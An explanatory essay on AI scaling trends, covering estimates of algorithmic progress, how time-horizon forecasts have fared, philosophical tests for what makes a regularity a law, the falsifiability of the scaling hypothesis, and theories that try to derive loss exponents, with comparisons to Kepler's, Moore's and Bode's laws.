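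Among leading models, compute and the year rise together, so the regression can barely separate their effects. Suppose that these models' scores rise by 15 points a year while their compute quadruples. Two different explanations fit this trend exactly. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, then compute accounts for 6 of the 15 points and better methods for 9, which means that methods become 8 times as efficient each year. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, then compute accounts for 9 points and methods for 6, and methods become only 2.5 times as efficient each year.

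Including models away from the frontier helps separate the effect of compute from that of date, because small recent models and large old ones weaken the correlation between the two. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. Their interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a gain in compute efficiency of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold per year.

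Small recent models introduce another confounder, however, because developers often distil them from a larger model. A cheap model can therefore match last year's leader partly because the leader exists. Whether an estimate should include this help depends on the question it is meant to answer. An estimate based on how fast cheap models catch up includes it, and will be higher than an estimate of how much cheaper it would be to build the leader from scratch.

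Controlled experiments suggest that estimates of algorithmic progress vary partly because some gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure their contributions, which explained a factor of less than 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. They found most of the remaining gain only when they trained models at several sizes and compared the transformer with the older LSTM network. The transformer's loss fell with a steeper exponent, so its advantage grew with scale.

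When two methods have different scaling exponents, the efficiency gain from switching to the better one depends on the amount of compute. For example, an old method's excess loss might fall with compute C as C^(−0.05) and a new one's as C^(−0.06), with the two equal at one unit of compute. The old method would then need about 4 times as much compute to match the new one at a thousand units, 16 times as much at a million and 63 times as much at a billion. A developer who switched once and then only enlarged its models would therefore seem to make algorithmic progress every year. By extrapolating such differences, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to transformers. Their result implies that small models improved much more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

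### How the forecasts have done

People can forecast with these trends without knowing their causes. An exponential fitted METR's data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and anyone who predicted then that horizons would keep growing exponentially was right. METR also reasonably objects to fitting an S-shaped curve, because until growth slows, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Developers have the same difficulty estimating irreducible loss.

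The forecasts have been much worse at predicting the amount of growth. At the original rate of one doubling every 7 months, horizons should have grown about 2.4-fold in the nine months after METR published its paper. In a January 2026 note, one of the paper's main authors put the actual growth at about 6-fold and complained that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

A related forecast failed sooner. Researchers had measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they made a median forecast that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that OpenAI's new model probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of the tasks, but even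 the estimate's lower limit of 8 minutes is above the level forecast for 2028.

Critics think the trends instead overestimate what AI can do in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the research tasks that AI can complete inside companies, and that the gap is widening. He relies largely on data from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

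Those four numbers support both sides. Fitting METR's curve to them, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's overall rates, but it starts from a far shorter horizon than METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The 80% horizon, which Naam emphasises, grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is crude because it extends the curve far below two hours and the mix of tasks may have changed. It still shows that, for the same agents, the length of task they sometimes finish can grow quickly while the length they finish reliably hardly changes.

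Forecasters who expect very rapid progress in 2027 mostly argue that AI is now speeding up its own development, so past rates are too low. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. If AI research does feed on itself, the old trend is no longer a guide, because the process that produced it has changed. The same is true of a slowdown. If half of the growth in time horizons came from increasing compute and developers stopped increasing it, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 262, even if methods kept improving at the same pace, and this could not have been predicted from the earlier data points. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months at Anthropic, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the 11 weeks and has little confidence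 in the conclusion.

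## What separates an empirical regularity from a law

Kepler's third law and Moore's law both began as lines fitted to data. In 1619 Kepler reported that the length of a planet's year follows a power law in its distance from the Sun, with an exponent of 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years, and it does. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead, and the industry roughly kept to that for decades.

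Kepler's law still holds, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Moore's law "dead" in 2019, as Reclaimed Systems' *Of Silicon Valley, AI, and the Laws of Infinite Growth* recounts. Both laws fitted their data well, so the quality of the fit doesn't explain the difference. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might.

### Five tests

The oldest idea is that a law is a regularity without exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes the regularity theory, usually traced to David Hume, in which laws only describe uniformities in the world and don't govern anything. But some statements that have no exceptions are not laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives the example that no sphere of gold is a mile wide. This is probably true for all time, but only because nobody will ever collect enough gold. The same statement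 about uranium is arguably a law, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989, because that much uranium would exceed its critical mass and explode.

The test also wrongly excludes Kepler's third law, which has exceptions. The planets pull on one another, and Jupiter's own mass makes its year about 0.05% shorter than the formula implies.

An obvious repair is to say that a law holds "other things being equal". The philosopher Marc Lange described a dilemma with this repair. The statement is false without the qualifier, but with it may mean only that the rule holds except when it doesn't. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* he argues that the qualifier can still have a definite meaning. His example is that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, except for people who had an aristocratic patron, committed fraud, showed unusual gallantry "or something like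 that". The list is open-ended, but people who understand it can tell which further cases belong on it. John Earman and John Roberts think the problem is badly posed, partly because philosophers can't agree on how to state it.

John Beatty argued in 1995 that biology has no laws of its own. Its generalisations either follow from mathematics, physics and chemistry, or describe what evolution happened to produce. Mendel's rule that a parent is equally likely to pass on either copy of a gene belongs to the second group. The mechanism behind it evolved, some genes already pass to more than half of the offspring, and further evolution could change the odds again. Kleiber's exponent also depends on what evolution produced, since even the network theory of metabolism assumes blood vessels that evolution has optimised.

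In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward tests a relation by whether it still holds when someone intervenes to change one of its variables. A relation can hold under some interventions and not others. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific*, the relation between a car's pedal position and its top speed holds for positions that nobody has tried, but not after certain changes to the engine. Kepler's law holds when the intervention changes the size of an orbit. If engineers move a satellite to an orbit four times as wide, it takes eight times (4^1.5) as long to go round.

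Moore's law is a weak candidate for a law because its variable is the date, which nobody can change while keeping everything else the same. Engineers could change the amount of research, though. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that each doubling of chip density had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With a constant research staff, the doublings would presumably have slowed much earlier. METR's trend in time horizons has the same weakness because it is also plotted against the date.

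In work from 1997 onwards, Sandra Mitchell rejects the sharp division between laws and accidents. She argues that every law depends on conditions that could have been different, and that laws differ in how stable those conditions are. Kepler's law depends on how gravity weakens with distance and on the Sun being far heavier than its planets. These conditions have held for more than four billion years. Moore's law depended on investment, competition and transistors that could still be made smaller, and those conditions lasted about fifty years.

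### Three claims about loss

A "scaling law" for language models may mean that loss falls with scale, that it falls as a power law (with or without a floor), or that the exponent has a particular value. The table applies each test to each claim.

| Test | Loss falls with scale | It falls as a power law | The exponent has a given value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| True other things being equal | Passes | Passes over the sizes tested | Passes only for one training method and kind of text |
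| Not a product of history (Beatty) | Partly passes | Unclear | Fails |
| Survives interventions (Woodward) | Passes | Survives changes in size | Survives changes in size, but not in text or method |
| Stability (Mitchell) | High | Fairly high | Low |

Loss does not always fall with scale, since repeating a small dataset too many times can raise it. Adding "other things being equal" is a fair defence of the claim only if the developer decides beforehand what has to be equal. If the condition is that the model is "well trained", and that just means "trained so that the loss falls", the claim is trivial. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge limits clear scaling laws to the relation between model size, the amount of text from a fixed source, and loss on held-out text from that source. He complains that people stretch the term to cover the much looser idea that more compute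 helps.

The claim that larger models do better is partly mathematical. A larger network can copy a smaller one of the same design by setting its extra connections to zero, so the lowest loss it could reach is never higher. But training may not find that loss. The mathematical result is also safe largely because it doesn't specify the size of the improvement. It would hold even if a model ten times larger were better by only a millionth.

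The power-law form has held across many training sweeps, which are interventions on size. It is less certain to hold under much better training. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* suggests that choosing the ideal optimiser and settings separately for each size might remove the power law in model size altogether, because training often fails to get small models to learn what they could represent.

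The exponent changes more easily. In the same paper, two-layer models of web text had an average size exponent of 0.35 when their starting values and learning rates were set in the standard way. The average was 0.50 with a scheme that adjusts both to the model's width, although those runs also used shorter passages and smaller batches. By contrast, Jupiter's moons follow Kepler's law with the same exponent as the planets, 1.5, and only the constant differs, because Jupiter is lighter than the Sun.

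So a claim can pass one test and fail another. An exponent from a careful sweep may hold while a team makes its models hundreds of times larger, yet change when the team trains them on different text. The statement about gold has no exceptions, but someone with enough gold could make it false.

A training run can miss the curve without any interference, merely because of an unlucky random seed. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, puts generalisations that hold only when the small details are right in a separate category, and argues that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to show that they can serve as laws. This problem is fairly mild for scaling curves, because a researcher can repeat the run with different seeds and measure how often it misses the curve.

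### Could any result refute the scaling hypothesis?

Philosophers of science also ask whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it wrong. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the idea that AI improves with scale. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law in compute, and the strong version is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as loss falls. They argue that the weak version is falsifiable but uninteresting by itself, and that the strong version matters more but is not falsifiable in its present form.

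Rushing and Gomez-Lavin state the weak scaling hypothesis both as the claim that loss decreases with compute and as the stronger claim that it does so as a power law with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35. Taken literally, that range excludes the exponent of −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, although they cite Kaplan's curves as support. Nobody treats the weak hypothesis as refuted, because people who use it let the exponent vary.

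They also write that the weak hypothesis would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. But a formula with a floor already implies flattening, and a researcher who fits the floor to the data can explain early flattening by raising it. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at one unit of compute and 2.5 at 100 units. The table shows the curve E + K·C^(−α) that passes exactly through those two results and a third, for three possible values of the third.

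| Loss at 10,000 units | Floor E | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2.375 | 0.35 |
| 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A curve of this kind can fit any third result between about 2.08 and 2.5, so three runs hardly test the formula. A fourth run does test it. For example, the curve for the middle row predicts a loss of 2.125 at a million units. But if chance can shift a run by 3.5%, any loss from 2.05 to 2.20 would be consistent with that prediction.

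The weak hypothesis would be false if loss rose despite fresh text and sensible settings, or if each hundredfold increase lowered loss by more than the last. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that it is falsifiable, but it is much harder to refute than they suggest. It becomes easy to refute only when someone publishes the constants, the target and the acceptable error before the run. Marin made this kind of forecast for its 25-billion-parameter model, and a 4% miss would have counted clearly against the curve.

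The strong hypothesis has a different problem, because no finite series of models can refute it. If a larger model shows no new abilities, a supporter can reply that they will appear at the next size. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call for researchers to predict exact abilities in advance and to register their methods and measures publicly. A prediction that a model trained with ten times the compute will solve half of a given set of multiplication problems is falsifiable. But if researchers can predict abilities this way, those abilities lack the unpredictability that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's definition requires. Registering predictions therefore replaces the strong hypothesis, as they state it, with a better one.

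Even if nobody can predict which abilities models will gain with more compute, a forecast of how many they will gain can be falsifiable. Seismologists can't say when the next large earthquake will strike, but they can estimate how many a region will have in a century, an estimate that could turn out to be wrong. A developer could similarly list 100 tasks on which today's models do no better than chance, and predict that models with ten times the compute will score above 50% on between 10 and 30 of them.

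Neither kind of forecast shows what a test measures, which is Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's deeper worry. Commentators have credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150, but IQ tests are informative about people because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Models' results don't show the same pattern. Psychologists can justify testing whether apes understand what others know, because apes evolved in groups where that understanding was useful. There is no comparable account for language models. A developer could correctly predict a model's score on such a test and still be wrong about the ability behind it. This matters less when the task is useful in itself, such as fixing a bug in a program.

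The link between loss and ability is also a hypothesis. Many researchers believe that a model can predict text well only by compressing it, and that the best compression is a model of the world that produced the text. Some evidence comes from networks trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which represent the board internally in a way that affects the moves they choose. But evidence from one board game is far from enough to show that lower loss always means a better model of the world.

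### Why loss might follow a power law

A regularity looks more like a law when a theory explains it and shows where it will stop holding. The most popular explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Millidge compares a network to a telescope pointed at a fractal in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), an essay he marks "pretty uncertain". In his account, a few coarse features explain most of the variation in the data, and there is always finer detail to find. Larger models learn more features, but each new one is less useful than the last.

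A short calculation shows how this produces a power law. Suppose that learning the k-th most useful feature lowers the loss by k^(−1−α), and that a model with N parameters learns the N most useful features. The loss that remains is the sum of the contributions of all the features it hasn't learned:

Σ k^(−1−α), for all k > N ≈ N^(−α)/α

This is a power law in N with exponent −α. On this theory, if the number of features a network learns is proportional to its size, the exponent depends only on how fast the features become less useful, so the text determines it. Millidge accepts that the design also affects the constants.

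Millidge had identified the features with patterns of correlation in the data, whose strengths follow a power law in real datasets. In *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), he concludes that this power law is necessary but not sufficient for loss to keep falling. For example, the statistics of a dataset of flips from many coins with varying degrees of bias can follow a power law, but once a model has learned a coin's bias, it has nothing more to learn about that coin. For loss to keep falling, the useful information must also be spread about evenly over coarse and fine detail. Millidge argues that this is common in nature because finer distinctions are individually rarer but correspondingly more numerous. Rare words, for instance, together make up a large share of any text.

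In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov present evidence that scaling laws don't require power laws in the data. They built a network of about 8,000 points by joining pairs at random with some 50,000 links. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point in walks that repeatedly move to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the points' frequencies nor the moves between them follow a power law, but the loss still fell along a power-law curve with a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

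The researchers compared each power law with an exponential curve, which also has three constants. The power law's average squared error was about 7 times lower for model size and 24 times lower for data. (Elsewhere the paper puts the advantage for data at 50 to 100 times in every case, but its own figures for this network don't support that.) This is good evidence against the exponential, but an exponential is a weak alternative because it reaches its floor abruptly. The paper doesn't test broken power laws on the walks, and it reports that the exponents depend on which part of the data the fit covers.

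The result is also less surprising than it sounds. A program that only counted how often each move occurs would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, because estimates of any fixed table of probabilities improve at this rate. The transformers improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75. So power-law loss doesn't require power-law data, but the much slower improvement on language may still come from the text. To find out, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a series of datasets, each closer to real language than the last.

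| Training data | Average size exponent | Average data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent halved between the simplest data and real text, with the same kind of model throughout. Its last three values are too close to tell apart, because fits vary by roughly 0.1. The general shape of the curve may therefore be common to learning from samples, while the text strongly affects how steep it is.

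### Has any theory predicted an exponent?

A theory that predicted in advance the exponent in a scaling law for loss would explain that law as Newton's theory of gravity explained Kepler's third law. Kepler found that a planet's orbital period is proportional to its average distance from the sun raised to the power 1.5. In 1687 Newton derived that exponent from the inverse-square law of gravity, and the same theory explained the small departures from Kepler's law.

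*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. A text therefore keeps introducing new words, but at a falling rate. The paper models text as a series of answers to numbered yes-or-no questions, some of which come up far more often than others. Each answer is new information only the first time it appears. If the total amount of new information grows with text length t as t^0.8, as studies using compression programs suggest, the rate of new information falls as t^(−0.2), and no model can make it fall any faster.

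The theorem gives upper limits of 0.2 for the data exponent and 0.25 for the size exponent. Kaplan's values of 0.095 and 0.076 are within these limits, but Hoffmann's values of 0.28 and 0.34 exceed them, as do the re-fitted ones. This doesn't cleanly refute the theory, because the 0.8 is an estimate and the theorem concerns loss on the least predictable stretch of text rather than average loss. But the theory isn't yet a guide to the data exponent's value, since careful sweeps put it near 0.3, above the limit of 0.2.

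Cagnetta and colleagues get closer. Their theory is about how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect links only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Looking further back makes the next token more predictable, and the uncertainty that remains above the floor shrinks as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

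excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured exponents are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Ten times the text should therefore let a model use context from about 3.7 times further back, which cuts the excess loss by about 35%. The predicted exponent for this decline is 0.185, with a standard error of 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141, with a standard error of 0.025. Both predictions agree with the training runs, though on TinyStories the agreement holds only up to the tenth of the twelve smallest datasets compared.

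The prediction is a real achievement because no constant in it was adjusted to match the loss curve. However, it still relied partly on measurement. Nobody can calculate γ directly from the text, so the researchers estimated it from models trained on the same text, including the largest in the study. The argument isn't circular, because they estimated γ from how loss depends on context length, not on the amount of data, and different designs gave similar values. But the two predicted exponents are less than two standard errors apart, so the results hardly test whether the theory correctly predicts differences between texts. The models also used only a few tens of tokens of context.

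Other theories derive the exponent from the network's structure. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives one part of the loss that falls as 1/width, because a model has to pack many more features into each layer than the layer has dimensions. Another part falls as 1/depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as width² × depth, so if width and depth increase in proportion, both parts fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent of about 0.33 is very close to Hoffmann's size exponent of 0.34. But Hoffmann's figure had been public for years before this derivation, and a different rule for widening and deepening the models would give a different exponent.

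No theory has yet predicted a scaling exponent for a large language model that researchers then confirmed with new training runs. A fair test would be to take a text corpus that nobody has used for a scaling sweep, measure β and γ, publish the predicted exponent and only then train the models.

### The case for the word "law"

According to the encyclopedia article *Laws of Nature*, Kepler helped establish the idea of a law as an observable, measurable regularity that people infer from phenomena and then use to predict and explain. By that definition, "scaling law" is a reasonable term. If a law needed a theory to explain it, Kepler's laws would not have qualified for almost seventy years. But listeners may take "law" to mean something that can't fail. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reminded an audience that scaling laws "are not physical laws" but empirical observations, in remarks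 reproduced on the blog New Savanna.

The history of astronomy also includes a less fortunate law. In the eighteenth century Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

Bode's law fitted the known planets well, apart from a gap at 2.8 astronomical units from the Sun. Then astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781 at 19.2, where the formula gives 19.6, and the asteroid Ceres in 1801 at almost exactly 2.8. The formula had predicted both distances before the discoveries, and in 1801 an astronomer could reasonably have trusted it as much as a developer now trusts a loss curve. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1, where the formula gives 38.8.
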